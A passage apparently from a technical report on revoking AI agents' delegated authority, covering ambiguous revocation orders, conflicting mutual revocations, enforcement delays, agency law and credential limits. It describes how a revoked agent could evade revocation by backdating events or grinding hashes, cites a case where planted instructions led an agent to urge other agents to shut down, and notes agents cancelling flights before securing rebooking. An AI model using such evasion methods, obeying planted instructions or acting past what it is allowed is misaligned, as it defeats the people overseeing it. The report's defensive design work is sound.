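| Pausing C and asking A | 5 | 5 |
| A second message after a rejection | 1 | 1 |

The expected costs are then:

| Response | Filing | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowest reading | 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 | 0.3 × 200 = 60 |
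| Widest reading | 0.7 × 20 = 14 | 0.7 × 20 = 14 |
| Reject | 1 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.2 | 1 + 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 40 = 89 |
| Suspend and ask | 5 | 5 |

For filing, the narrow reading has the lowest expected loss, and suspension never does. For payments, suspension has the lowest expected loss if the probability p that A wanted everything stopped is between 2.5% and 75%, since it beats the narrow reading when 5 < 200p and the wide one when 5 < 20(1 − p). The service could therefore suspend C's payments and let C continue filing.

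The fixed hour biases the comparison against rejecting an ambiguous revocation. A might answer a rejection within a minute, while a wrong narrow reading could go unnoticed for a day. In that case, rejecting the revocation would often be better than reading it narrowly.

A suspension also has to take effect outside the agent's own software. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested agent frameworks that can pause for a person's approval before an action. In every framework that could also run actions in parallel, other actions went ahead during the pause. The gateway should therefore refuse C's payments itself.

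### False alarms and half-finished work

A rule of stopping when in doubt lets anyone who can create doubt disrupt the firm. Perez reports that one British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, causing more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Agents can also spread false instructions to stop. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an outsider planted instructions in a document that an agent relied on, and the agent then tried to get other agents to shut down.

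The cost comparison answers part of this objection. If each pause costs 5 units, suspending payments reaches the break-even point when only one message in 40 comes from someone who really needs everything stopped. But that assumes false messages are occasional. Someone who sends one every hour could keep C suspended indefinitely, so the service also needs limits on who can trigger a pause and how often.

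Railways limit what a passenger alarm can do. On current trains, an alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. The firm could likewise treat an unsigned message as an alert to the security officer and let only known principals trigger a suspension. Each suspension would have a time limit, and a sender would need new grounds to renew it. A thief with A's key could still disrupt A's work, but only until somebody noticed.

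Making the stop too hard to use can also cause harm. Washington's transit authority once did not publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters would press them. It ordered prominent signs after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

The other objection is that some tasks are dangerous to leave half done. A chemical plant that stops abruptly can release the gas its operators wanted to contain. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentAbstain* that some agents cancelled a traveller's flight before checking that they could book another. Stopping an agent between cancelling and rebooking would also strand the traveller. In the payment example, suspension is worse than the narrow reading if a pause costs more than 60 units.

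Stopping can also switch off a safeguard. At Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013, firefighters responding to a locomotive fire on a parked oil train shut down the engine, as railway instructions directed. That left no engine running to supply air to the brakes. The train rolled into the town and 47 people died. Similarly, if C also checks for duplicate invoices, suspending all of C stops that check.

These cases need a planned stop more than a weaker rule. When US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, they let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. A grant can similarly list the few closing steps an agent may finish during a suspension and the checks that must keep running. The Decentralized Identity Foundation accepts such exceptions to denial by default if someone has designed and justified them beforehand. The grantor should write the list, since C could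 otherwise describe any task as too dangerous to interrupt.

If A doesn't answer, the service needs someone else to ask. One proposal in the same threat model is to pass authority to a person named in advance when the original holder is unreachable. Without such a person, a suspension meant to last an hour could become permanent because no one lifts it.

### A revocation with a single reading

A revocation has one reading if it answers each question that A's message left open:

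| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Grant G3 |
| Version | C only, not C2 |
| Reach | Also ends grants that rest on G3 alone |
| Sender and right to revoke | A, as grantor of G3, with A's signature |
| Start | 10:00 today; C's earlier grants are judged by its rights when it made them |
| Kind | Suspension until noon on Friday, then G3 resumes |
| Later grants | Allowed |
| Unfinished work | C may complete the closing steps listed in G3 |
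| Reason | A is checking a disputed invoice |

A system can leave out a field if its rules fix the answer for every revocation. Rissanen and Seitz's model requires only the revoker and the policy's identifier, because every revocation cascades, none blocks a later grant, and none affects a parallel grant from someone else. One word can also fill several fields. In *AIP* (2026), a draft protocol for agent identity submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, the type "full_revoke" also applies to an agent's child agents. For an emergency stop, AEGIS's *AIAM-1*, a specification for governing agents, requires a record of the target, its type, the principal who authorised the stop and the reason.

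The completed form should be sent as a signed statement. IETF's *Revocation Statement* (2026), another draft, objects that a status flag on a server doesn't help a party that needs to carry the proof elsewhere or check it offline. D's employer is in that position.

People will keep writing "stop the payments agent", so something has to turn the sentence into fields. A language model can propose the fields, but it shouldn't choose among possible readings on its own. *AgentAbstain* gave 17 models pairs of tasks, one clear and one altered so that the agent should refuse or ask. Where the alteration made the requested action ambiguous, the best model handled both versions correctly in 53% of pairs and the worst in 19%. The models were no more careful when a task would change data than when it only asked for information. These were general office and travel tasks, not revocations, and the models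 date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

The service should therefore suspend C's payments, use the delegation graph to work out what the proposed fields would do, and show A the results before making anything permanent. For G3, the confirmation might read: "C will stop paying invoices for you. It will still pay them for B, and D's transfer of 40 units will go ahead." A may never have heard of D, in which case A could not have mentioned its transfer in the original message.

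## Conflicting revocations

Two acts conflict when each would be valid on its own but they cannot both take full effect. Suppose planner A sends a complete, unambiguous revocation aimed at planner B while B sends one aimed at A, and each has the right to do so. The firm's service can't simply carry out both, because each revocation removes the right that the other depends on.

Some conflicts, such as one authority permitting what another forbids, don't depend on timing. Others arise because two acts are concurrent, meaning neither author had seen the other's act.

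### When one authority permits what another forbids

Planner A permits the shared agent C to pay any supplier. The firm's security officer forbids payments to suppliers abroad. When C asks to pay a foreign supplier 40 units, the gateway finds one policy that allows the payment and one that refuses it, so it needs a combining rule. XACML, the policy language behind Rissanen and Seitz's model, offers several, including these three:

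| Rule | How it decides | C's payment | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny overrides | One applicable denial is enough to refuse | Refused | Anyone who can write a denial can stop work |
| Permit overrides | One applicable permission is enough to allow | Allowed | One careless grantor defeats every ban |
| First applicable | The first policy in the list that covers the request decides | Depends on the list | Whoever orders the list has the last word |

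"Deny overrides" suits revocation best because a ban holds even when someone adds a conflicting permission. This also makes exceptions harder to add. If the officer wants to spare one trusted foreign supplier, a new permission won't help, and the officer has to rewrite the ban. Under "first applicable", the officer can put the exception above the ban, but someone who puts a broad permission at the top of the list overrides the bans below it, perhaps without noticing.

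When a firm keeps several copies of its policies, "first applicable" works only if every copy has the same list in the same order. "Deny overrides" and "permit overrides" give the same answer whatever order the policies arrive in.

One earlier system applies the cautious approach to whole policies, as Kuessner, Mogk and colleagues (2026), in *GUARDTs*, explain. If two administrators edit a policy concurrently, it keeps only the permissions found in both versions. Suppose C may pay domestic suppliers, and one administrator adds foreign suppliers while another adds refunds. The result is

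{domestic, foreign} ∩ {domestic, refunds} = {domestic}.

Both additions disappear, although neither administrator meant to forbid anything.

A combining rule works only if the gateway already knows which policies are valid, so it can't settle a dispute in which each side's denial takes away the other's right to issue denials.

### When a revocation crosses with an action

A revokes G3 while C, which hasn't received the revocation, makes a payment under it. A central service would settle the conflict by which message arrived first. Some systems have no such service, and each participant keeps a copy of the records, changes it while offline, and merges it with the others later. These systems often use conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs), which are data structures designed so that copies that have received the same events reach the same state.

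Each event carries cryptographic hashes of the latest events its author had seen. If following these hashes leads from event b back to event a, then a came first, written a ≺ b. If neither event can be reached from the other this way, they are concurrent, written a ∥ b.

GUARDTs is a design for shared data on devices whose owners don't trust one another. A change u counts only if

u ≺ r for every revocation r of the authority behind u,

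so a change concurrent with a revocation is void. In the example that Kuessner and colleagues give, Alice learns that somebody has stolen Eve's tablet, and she revokes its access. Alice had already seen Eve's first update, which stands. She had not seen the second, so the system drops it, even if Eve wrote it before the theft.

The rule is this strict because a revoked agent can backdate its actions. Whoever creates an event chooses which earlier events it cites, so a revoked agent can leave out the revocation and make a new action look concurrent with it. *Towards System-Oriented Formal Verification of Local-First Access Control* (Jacob, Stuber and Hartenstein, 2026) concludes that a revocation must therefore apply to concurrent actions as well as later ones. Nobody can postdate an action, because that would require citing the hash of an event that doesn't exist yet.

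The rule also protects groups from a member who does damage while being removed. Matrix Conference's *Practical Insights on Matrix from Decentralized Systems Theory* (2025) describes a chat room in which Alice bans Bob while Bob bans all the other members. If Bob's concurrent bans counted, the room would lose nearly everyone.

GUARDTs lets a revoked device read updates that were concurrent with its revocation, because nobody can take back data that a device has already received.

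Whether a grant survives a simultaneous revocation depends on which grant the revocation names. In the design by Jacob and colleagues, a revocation must name a grant that already exists in the revoker's copy. If B writes C a new grant while A revokes C's existing grant G3, the new grant survives. If C uses G3 to write D a grant at the same time, D's grant is void.

Voiding concurrent actions lets revokers cancel work that has already been done. *The Magic of Distributed Access Control* (robin.town, 2024) points out that a dishonest administrator can cancel earlier work by pretending not to have seen it, even if the work was done before the administrator had any power. In a speed test of GUARDTs, one revocation, concurrent with all 100,000 updates, cancelled about a third of them, and the system recomputed the data in about 147 milliseconds. That is quick enough for a shared document, but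 recomputing a ledger doesn't recover money that a bank has already sent.

A cancelled action can also become valid again. Suppose C makes a payment, and A, which hasn't seen it, revokes C's grant, which voids the payment. The firm, which has seen the payment but not A's revocation, then takes away A's right to revoke. This voids A's revocation and makes the payment valid again. Jacob and colleagues describe this as an anomaly that results from letting revocations apply to concurrent events.

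GUARDTs avoids conflicting revocations because no revocation can cancel another. A participant may revoke only grants it made and grants that derive from them, and its revocations count even after it has lost its own authority. Nobody can revoke the root's grant. These rules also prevent two participants from revoking each other's original authority. However, they let a revoked participant backdate a revocation and void past work by those it had authorised, and they leave no way to remove a root whose key has been stolen.

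### The Duelling Admins problem

Dougal (2026), in *ERA*, calls the mutual case the Duelling Admins problem. Kegan Dougal works for Element, a company that develops software for Matrix, a messaging network in which many independent servers keep copies of each chat room. The firm's planners can't yet duel, because each can revoke only grants that it made. Suppose the firm now gives each planner the right to revoke the other, and keeps its registry in two copies that have temporarily lost contact:

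1. Both copies list A and B as planners with equal rights.
2. A revokes B through the first copy, which checks A's right and accepts.
3. B revokes A through the second copy, which checks B's right and accepts.
4. The copies reconnect and exchange events, so each now has both revocations.
5. Both copies must reach the same result, but if A's revocation takes effect first, B had no right to make its own, and the reverse is also true.

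The order of events has to affect the result here, whereas in some earlier frameworks it did so by accident. A's revocation, a, and B's revocation, b, are both valid in S, the state before either revocation. But b is not valid in S + a, the state after a, and a is not valid in S + b.

Dougal judges remedies partly by whether a user can influence the outcome of a conflict, including one that the user manufactured. The table applies this test. Its last column covers the case where B has properly revoked A, and A then backdates a reply so that the two revocations look concurrent.

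| Remedy | Honest clash | A backdates a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Both revocations stand | The firm has no planner | A removes B as well |
| Neither stands | Both planners stay | A stays |
| The senior planner wins | The senior stays | A stays if A is senior |
| Timestamps or hashes set the order | Either may win | A chooses data that make it win |
| The administrators vote | The majority decides | A backdates extra voters |

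Letting both revocations stand can be harmless in an informal group. In *Group consistency with removal*, a mailing-list discussion of group chats where anyone can add or remove members, Trevor wrote that two people removing each other "seems OK". Letting both stand is worse for a payment account with two planners, but it does at least remove A. If neither stands, no planner can ever remove an equal who is willing to lie.

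Dougal takes the seniority rule from a keynote, Kleppmann's *Byzantine Eventual Consistency and Local-First Access Control* (2025). The group's creator has rank 1, and anyone added by a user of rank i has rank i + 1. Hashes of the events that added the users break ties. If A ranks above B, whoever holds A's key can override any revocation B issues, even if they stole the key.

Seniority also fails to settle conflicts between two acts by the same party. Suppose A gives up its planner's rights, then backdates a revocation of B so that it looks concurrent with the resignation. Because both events come from A, their ranks are equal and their order depends on details that A controls, which lets A use a right it has given up.

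Ordering the events by timestamp or hash treats equals more evenly but is easier to manipulate. A can write an earlier time on its reply. If the lowest hash wins, A can change something trivial, such as a space in the message, and compute the hash again. The chance that at least one of k random hashes is lower than B's is

k / (k + 1),

so 99 versions give A a 99% chance. B can do the same in response, and the registry then reverses itself each time a new winner arrives. Trevor noticed a similar problem with rules that favour the latest time, since a change dated to the maximum possible time can never be superseded.

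In a vote, each administrator reports which revocation it saw first. If only A and B vote, they tie. In a larger group, A can create puppet administrators, backdate their creation to before its own removal, and have them vote. Dougal accepts that strict control over new accounts would reduce this risk. The firm could apply such control to its planners more easily than an open chat network could to its users.

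Forbidding equals to revoke each other doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose A made B a planner. A can backdate its own resignation to just before that promotion. Once the copies place the resignation before the promotion, A had no right to promote B, so B loses its authority.

That trick can be detected, because A's resignation is concurrent with another of A's own events, and an honest participant normally cites its own latest event. A system could exclude anyone who breaks this rule. But restoring a phone or database from a backup can break it by accident, and excluding A together with its promotion of B would give A what it wanted. A more careful liar also can't be detected this way, because it cites all its own events and omits only someone else's.

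### Why the record is not enough

Dougal compares two histories. In one, A and B revoke each other at the same time because the network is slow. In the other, B receives A's revocation and retaliates with a backdated revocation of A. A should win in the second history, but B should have a fair chance in the first.

Both histories leave the same graph of events. Any rule R that uses only the graph must therefore treat them alike:

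G_honest = G_retaliation, so R(G_honest) = R(G_retaliation).

If R always resolves retaliation in A's favor, it also resolves every honest conflict in A's favor. Dougal concludes that the decision needs information from outside the record.

The argument holds for any fixed rule that uses only the graph, including any sorting method, but it assumes that equals should be able to revoke each other. The robin.town post advises against giving administrators mutually exclusive powers, and suggests that only someone higher up should be able to demote them, or that they should step down voluntarily. Under that approach, the outside information enters earlier, when somebody decides who ranks above whom.

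### An arbiter that fixes the order afterwards

Dougal's proposal, Epoch-Resolved Arbitration (ERA), adds a participant called a finality arbiter. From time to time, the arbiter publishes an epoch event, which lists the latest events in its own copy. Those events and everything they build on form an epoch, a batch whose place in the order is settled. All later batches come after it in the order, whatever their events cite.

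Suppose B revokes A at 10:00, and the arbiter includes the revocation in an epoch at 10:01. At 10:05, A writes a revocation of B that cites nothing after 9:59. The two revocations are concurrent in the event graph. But A's revocation isn't in the settled epoch, so every copy applies it after B's. By then, A no longer has the right to revoke anyone.

In an honest clash, the arbiter doesn't establish who acted first. If an epoch closes between the arrival of the two revocations, the one that reached the arbiter first wins, which favours the planner with the better connection. If both arrive in the same epoch, the copies fall back on an ordinary rule such as timestamps or hashes. A quick retaliation can therefore still succeed. Dougal suggests that arbiters could issue an epoch event whenever somebody's role is reduced, which would leave less time to retaliate.

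Participants also have to trust the arbiter. It could sign two competing epochs and so change the order of past events. Its signatures would prove this, and participants could then switch to the next arbiter on an agreed list. The new arbiter might group the events differently, however. Encrypting the events would make it harder for the arbiter to tell whom a given order would help. Neither measure stops the arbiter from delaying an epoch.

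Until the arbiter speaks, decisions are provisional. An event m is final when

for every event m′ with m′ ∥ m, m′ does not roll back m,

where rolling back means that m has no effect on the result once m′ is included. This covers events that haven't arrived yet, so one copy can't establish it alone. If the arbiter goes offline, people can keep working and settled epochs stay settled, but everything newer remains open to reversal. Dougal would let each application choose which operations wait for finality. Posting a message could go ahead at once, while a bank transfer should probably wait. ERA is so far a concept, and Dougal reports no trial of it.

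### Matrix and Keyhive

Matrix uses rank to prevent most cases where two users revoke each other's authority. Under *Room Version 12*, Matrix's current rules for chat rooms, nobody may demote a user of equal or higher power. When concurrent acts conflict, the more powerful user's act comes first. If the users have equal power, the act with the earlier timestamp comes first, and if the timestamps also match, the one with the lower event identifier does. A room's creators have infinite power, and the list of creators never changes, so they can't demote each other or themselves.

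This prevents creators from revoking each other's authority, but it also means that a bad creator can't be removed, so the remaining users would have to move to a new room. Dougal notes that a creator's server could act as the arbiter, since everyone in the room already has to trust the creator. But if that server disappears, the room has no arbiter to make decisions final.

Replacing it with a committee of servers would help few Matrix rooms, because a committee needs at least three servers. In March 2026, Dougal examined 213,490 rooms with at least three privileged users and found that in most of them, all those users were on one server domain.

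Conflicting revocations are harder to resolve in Keyhive, a research project for shared documents that people can edit offline. Ink & Switch's *Welcome to the Keyhive* asks what should happen when a document has exactly two admins who concurrently revoke each other, and leaves the answer to a later post. The lab's longer notebook, *Keyhive*, rejects one established protocol for group encryption keys because it needs a central server to choose between concurrent operations. The notebook also calls for access rules simple enough for users to predict, which will be difficult if a decision can change days later when someone's laptop reconnects.

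Jacob and colleagues say that neither project has a machine-checked proof of its access rules. Their own proofs, from April 2026, cover three simplified designs. Only one allows revocation after the group has started, and in that design only the group's creator can revoke, so two members cannot revoke each other. They list concurrent mutual revocation among the problems to solve or prevent before they add delegation.

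### Deciding first and reconciling later

Jacob and Hartenstein (2025) formally describe systems like Matrix in *To the Best of Knowledge and Belief*. In conventional access control, participants coordinate before they decide and act. In what they call eventually consistent access control, each participant decides from its own copy, acts, and reconciles with the others afterwards. A cash machine works this way when it pays out while offline and the bank checks for overdrafts later.

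Their model keeps two orders of events. The storage order records which events each author cited and never changes. A participant stores an event if the events cited in it give its author the necessary permission. The execution order puts all known events in a single sequence, and an event takes effect only if the events before it in that sequence permit it. A newly received revocation can enter the sequence at any point consistent with the storage order, so an event that has already taken effect may later lose that effect.

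In one example, a patient, a doctor and an insurer share a medical record. The doctor updates the patient's personal details while offline. Meanwhile, the patient revokes the doctor's right to change them. The doctor's copy shows the new details until the doctor reconnects, then goes back to the old ones.

The model lets participants decide without waiting for the network, and it tolerates any number of malicious participants short of all of them, while a group that must agree in advance can tolerate fewer than a third. But it can enforce only rules that still hold after separate copies merge, which excludes limits on spending or on the size of a set. If one copy approves 60 of C's 100 units and another approves a different 60, each decision is correct locally, but C has spent 120.

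### When the two planners revoke each other

A central ledger avoids most of these problems. It orders all requests by arrival, so if B's revocation arrives first, the ledger rejects A's reply. A can't backdate a request because the ledger sets the order. However, nobody can revoke authority while the ledger is unreachable.

This drawback is minor for the firm. C's payments have to go through the gateway, and if the gateway can't act without the ledger, an outage that blocks revocations also blocks payments. A ledger can also enforce the budget, which separate copies can't. Deciding first makes more sense for work such as drafting or filing, where a later reversal does little harm.

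A ledger still favors whoever revokes first. If a thief has A's key and revokes B before B revokes A, the ledger correctly records the order, and B, the honest planner, loses its authority. The robin.town post gives this as a reason not to let administrators demote each other even in a central system, because one compromised account could lock out all the rest.

The firm would do better to let each planner suspend the other but not revoke it. A suspended planner should keep only the power to suspend its rival in return. If each suspends the other, both suspensions stand until the firm decides. This is the "both stand" remedy with a time limit, and A gains nothing by retaliating except a pause for B. The firm can also find out things that no event graph contains, such as whether somebody has stolen a key or which planner was paying false invoices. ERA's arbiter only puts events in order, and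 that order may favour the wrong planner.

The pause has to cover C and D as well, or a compromised planner could go on spending through them. If G1 and G2 are both out of use, neither C nor D has support, just as C had none when both planners withdrew from it at once. A thief with one planner's key could therefore stop every supplier payment until someone at the firm responds. To limit the damage, the firm could give C a small direct grant that neither planner can suspend, to cover bills that can't wait.

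## When a revocation takes effect

Suppose the firm decides to end all of the shared agent C's authority, and nobody disputes the order or misreads it. The order still takes time to reach everyone it concerns, and something different ends at each point on the way. With invented times:

| Time | Event | What ends |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The firm's owner decides to revoke | Nothing yet |
| 10:00:20 | The revocation service records the order | The issue of new credentials to C |
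| 10:00:25 | C receives the order | C's actual authority, under the usual legal rule |
| 10:01:00 | The gateway begins to refuse C's requests | C's ability to pay from the account |
| 15:00:00 | The firm tells its suppliers | The suppliers' grounds for relying on C |

The events can also come in another order. For example, a gateway may refuse C before C learns of the revocation. If C makes a payment at 10:00:40, the service's log will show it after the revocation and the gateway's log before, and both logs will be accurate.

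The gap between recording a revocation and enforcing it can be long even at a large company. In 2026, researchers at the security firm Aikido deleted Google API keys, the strings that let a program use a Google service, and kept sending requests with them. Over ten trials, the deleted keys worked for an average of 16 minutes and up to 23, according to TechNadu's *Google API Keys Remain Usable After Deletion for up to 23 Minutes*. Some servers refused a key within seconds while others still accepted it. Google told users in its console that a deleted key could no longer make requests, TechRadar reported, but gave them no way to find out when the key had actually stopped working. Google treated the delay as a known property of the system and declined to fix it. But its service account keys stop working in about five seconds, according to Hackread's *Deleted Google API Keys Remain Active up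 to 23 Minutes, Study Finds*, so a 23-minute delay seems avoidable.

### What outsiders may still rely on

At 10:30, C tells a supplier that the firm will pay a 40-unit invoice, and the supplier ships the goods. The gateway will refuse the payment, but the firm may owe the money anyway, because C could make the promise without going through the gateway.

Agency law distinguishes actual authority from apparent authority, and a revocation may end them at different times. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of US law, an agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to it, that the principal wants it to act. It has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes it is authorised and that belief is traceable to the principal's own words or conduct. A revocation ends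 actual authority once the agent has notice of it. Under section 3.11, however, the "termination of actual authority does not by itself end any apparent authority", which lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is still authorised.

A supplier that has dealt with C for months with the firm's approval, and has not heard of the revocation, could therefore hold the firm to C's promise. A principal can be bound this way without having been careless. In *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879, a man's insanity ended his agent's actual authority, but he remained bound to a trader who had no notice of the insanity. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that the law puts this risk on the principal because nobody would want to deal with agents if their principals could keep the good deals and disown the bad ones.

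The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, so it applies to software only by analogy. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) makes that analogy and concludes that a firm remains exposed to liability after it revokes an AI agent's authority, because ordinary notices can't keep up with an agent that deals with many parties at machine speed. The firm would probably struggle to avoid liability by blaming the program. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

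Whether a third party has notice that an agent's authority has ended depends on how that party came to trust the agent. UNIDROIT's *Authority of Agents*, part of a set of model rules for international contracts, makes the end of authority effective against a third party only if that party "knew or ought to have known" of it. In one of its examples, a company announces a new branch manager in the local newspaper and later revokes the manager's authority. A similar notice in the same newspaper is enough to make the revocation effective against third parties. In another, a retailer has repeatedly ordered goods through a sales representative, whose authority ends when the principal goes bankrupt. The official announcement of the bankruptcy is not enough by itself to make the end of authority effective against the retailer.

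By the same reasoning, if the firm introduced C to suppliers through a public page listing its agents, it could probably revoke C's authority there too. An entry in a registry that suppliers never consult would be weaker notice. The rule also covers restrictions, so if the firm cuts C's limit from 100 units to 60, a supplier that knows only the old limit can still rely on the old one.

When a supplier's own software takes the orders, it is harder to decide what the supplier ought to have known. People who take orders by telephone can't be expected to ring head office each time, but a program could check C's status in a fraction of a second. However, *AI Agents and the Law* says that a third party has no general duty to verify an agent's authority. If C's credential has an expiry time, a supplier that has seen it can hardly claim to have relied on the credential after that time. Blycha and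 colleagues propose settling the rest by a contract in which the supplier agrees to check C's credential before each deal, and a recorded revocation counts as notice from the time it is recorded.

Such a clause makes the supplier bear the risk of delays in the firm's own systems. If the status service takes as long to show a revocation as Google's deleted keys take to stop working, a supplier could check, be told that the agent still has authority, and yet be treated as having had notice. It would be fairer to date the notice from when a check would have revealed the revocation. Blycha and colleagues accept that a registry entry's effect on outsiders with no contract depends on legislation.

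### Four ways to limit the delay

The firm can shorten the period in which C's revoked credential still works by notifying everyone at once, checking its status when C uses it, making it expire soon, or limiting how many actions it allows. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares these methods by the largest number of unauthorised actions each allows after a revocation. Let v be the number of actions an agent takes per tick, a fixed unit of simulated time, and let d be the network delay in ticks. Parakhin's main example has v = 100:

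| Method | Most actions after revocation | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Notify holders immediately | v × d | 100 × 5 = 500 |
| Check every c ticks | v × (d + c) | 100 × (1 + 23) = 2,400 |
| Let the credential expire after T ticks | v × T | 100 × 60 = 6,000 |
| Let it lapse after n actions | n | 50 |

Immediate notification works well when the network is fast, but a quick agent can take many actions during even a short delay. The notification also has to reach every recipient. If one is offline, the service must either wait for it or proceed without informing it.

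Parakhin calls the second method "check-on-use", though the simulated agent checks only once every 23 ticks. Checking before every action would reduce that wait to the moment between the check and the action, but it would also add a network trip to each action. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes the extra trip as acceptable in most cases, and proposes tokens that last about five minutes as the alternative. An agent that acts ten times a second could take 3,000 actions in those five minutes.

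A credential with an expiry time stops working at that time without anyone sending a message. The 6,000 actions in the table are the worst case. If the revocation comes at a random point in the credential's life, about half of that life remains on average.

The action limit is the only bound that does not depend on v. C receives a credential for n actions and must request another from the issuing service once it has used them all. If C has used k of those actions when the firm revokes its authority, it can take at most n − k more before it has to make a request, which the service then refuses. A faster agent reaches the refusal sooner but cannot take more actions. A rate limit slows the agent but leaves the credential valid, so an agent held to ten actions per tick could still take 600 actions before a 60-tick expiry.

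With an action limit alone, however, a slow agent can keep its authority for a long time. If C pays two invoices a day, a 50-action credential could outlast its revocation by 25 days. The firm can set both limits, so that the number of unauthorised actions is at most

min(n, v × T).

Parakhin's banking scenario shows that an action limit helps little when agents act slowly. Ten agents form a chain of delegations, and each acts in about half of the ticks. After a revocation, they took about 32 unauthorised actions under a 60-action limit, 30 under expiry and 15 under immediate notification.

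The simulation adds little to the formulas. In the 100-action example, one agent acts at a constant speed and loses its authority at the start, so the program multiplies the same numbers as the table and gets the same answers in all ten runs. The match for periodic checks also depends on a changed input, because Parakhin's prediction uses a network delay of 1 tick, while the scenario specifies 5. With 5, the bound would be 2,800. In a third scenario, Parakhin reports that action limits allowed 184 times fewer unauthorised actions than expiry. The size of that advantage depends on the settings, since the credential lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300, so no credential could expire.

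The bound of n also applies to each permission separately, so an agent with ten permissions, each limited to 50 actions, could take 500 actions after a revocation. If C holds one credential under each planner's grant and D holds another, all three allowances add together. The gateway has to count the actions, since a compromised agent could ignore its own count. Several gateways would need to share one count or divide the limit between them.

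A lower limit means more frequent checks. If renewing a credential takes as long as one action, the overhead for a limit of n is 1/n, which is 2% for a limit of 50 and 10% for a limit of 10. Below a limit of about 5, the method loses most of its advantage over checking every time.

The limit restricts how many actions an agent can take, not how much harm each one does. Parakhin accepts that a compromised agent could use its last 50 actions to do the most damage it can. For C's payments, the budget from its grant is the more useful limit, because C can't lose more than 100 units however many transfers it makes. No such budget limits the harm from deleting files or sending confidential messages, so for those actions the firm may prefer to check every time, despite the overhead.

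### What proves that a revocation is complete

An operator who revokes a stolen credential wants to know when it is safe to stop worrying. A message such as "revocation delivered" may come too early. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages, whose labels have nothing to do with agent C or its successors:

| Stage | What has happened |
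|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sending service has queued a signed message |
| C2 | The receiving service has acknowledged the message |
| C3 | The receiving service has verified and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has begun to refuse the grant and has issued a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden effect has occurred through any gateway during a set period |

A receiving service here is a relay that passes revocations on to several gateways. For a revoked grant e, let G(e) be the set of gateways that might accept it, and let W be the observation period. The revocation is complete when

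C0(e) holds and, for every g in G(e), both C4(g, e) and C5(g, e, W) hold.

Stages C1 to C3 show progress but aren't part of the definition, and Liu and colleagues prove that they can't replace the later stages. As in Dougal's argument about retaliation, two different runs can leave the same records, here up to C3. In the first, every gateway starts to refuse requests. In the second, the relay can't reach one gateway, which goes on accepting them. A test that uses only those records must give both runs the same answer, so it either wrongly reports the second run as complete or can never confirm that the first is. The proof doesn't rule out a system with stronger guarantees, such as one whose gateways stop by themselves when they no longer receive updates.

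For the second run, Liu and colleagues used 16 cloud machines, including eight gateways, two relays that each served four of them, and Keycloak, an open-source identity server. When a user was logged out, Keycloak sent a signed revocation to both relays. A firewall rule on the second relay blocked only its messages to its own gateways. That relay still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so Keycloak received no indication of a problem.

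The researchers then sent the gateways 225 requests, each to create a file or a database row. They counted the results in the storage systems instead of relying on the gateways' replies. None of the 225 requests took effect with normal delivery, but 112 did with the firewall rule in place. After the researchers removed the rule and the gateways caught up, the number returned to zero. They repeated this 30 times on each of two sets of machines and got the same counts every time.

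The design fixed the figure of 112 in advance. The program sent requests to the eight gateways in turn, so each got 28, except for one gateway under the first relay that got one extra. The second relay's four gateways received 4 × 28 = 112. If that relay had served two gateways, the result would have been about a quarter of the requests instead of half. The experiment shows that complete delivery records can coexist with gateways that enforce nothing. It doesn't estimate how often this happens, and repeating a fixed set-up 60 times doesn't make the evidence 60 times stronger.

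In a smaller test, researchers gave a live GPT-4.1 mini agent ten file and database tasks and revoked its authority after its first tool call. When the gateways had enforced the revocation, they refused all 31 later calls. When the relay couldn't reach the gateways, the agent made 344 more calls, which caused 145 changes. Refused agents tend to give up earlier, so the two totals don't measure the same workload. The agent completed its task in only four of the 60 runs across all conditions, so the test is more informative about access than about useful work.

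Receipts from the gateways aren't always enough to show that a revocation is complete either. Liu and colleagues wrote a program that gathers the evidence and tested it on eight cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. A rule based on storage by the relay (C3) classified all eight as complete, and one based on the gateways' receipts (C4) classified six as complete, including cases where a forbidden effect had already occurred. Their program, which also checks C5, classified all eight correctly, though they had designed the cases around its rules. The program keeps a finding that a forbidden effect occurred, even if the missing receipt turns up later.

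For C, the hard part would be compiling the list G(e). The program can confirm revocation only at registered gateways, so it would miss a payment made with a forgotten bank password. C5 is also weak evidence if C attempts nothing during the observation period. Unlike the researchers in the main experiment, the firm does not know which requests are coming. It could send its own harmless test request to every gateway under the revoked grant and confirm that each one refuses.

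### When a gateway is cut off

A gateway that can't be reached can't receive a revocation under any protocol. Until the connection returns, it must either refuse requests (failing closed) or accept some that may rest on authority the firm has already revoked (failing open).

The *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a prototype gateway, fails closed. If it can't reach the revocation service, it assumes that the certificate in front of it is out of date. Otherwise a thief with a revoked certificate could cut the gateway's connection and carry on. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) allows a short grace period. If t is the current time, t₀ the last successful contact and E the length of an epoch, the gateway refuses every action once

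t − t₀ > E.

Its designers admit that an attacker who jams the network for long enough can halt every agent in the area, which could be serious in medical monitoring or on an electricity grid. They recommend backup connections. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* likewise does not treat a revocation as finished when evidence about enforcement is missing. The result is "indeterminate" unless there is proof of a violation.

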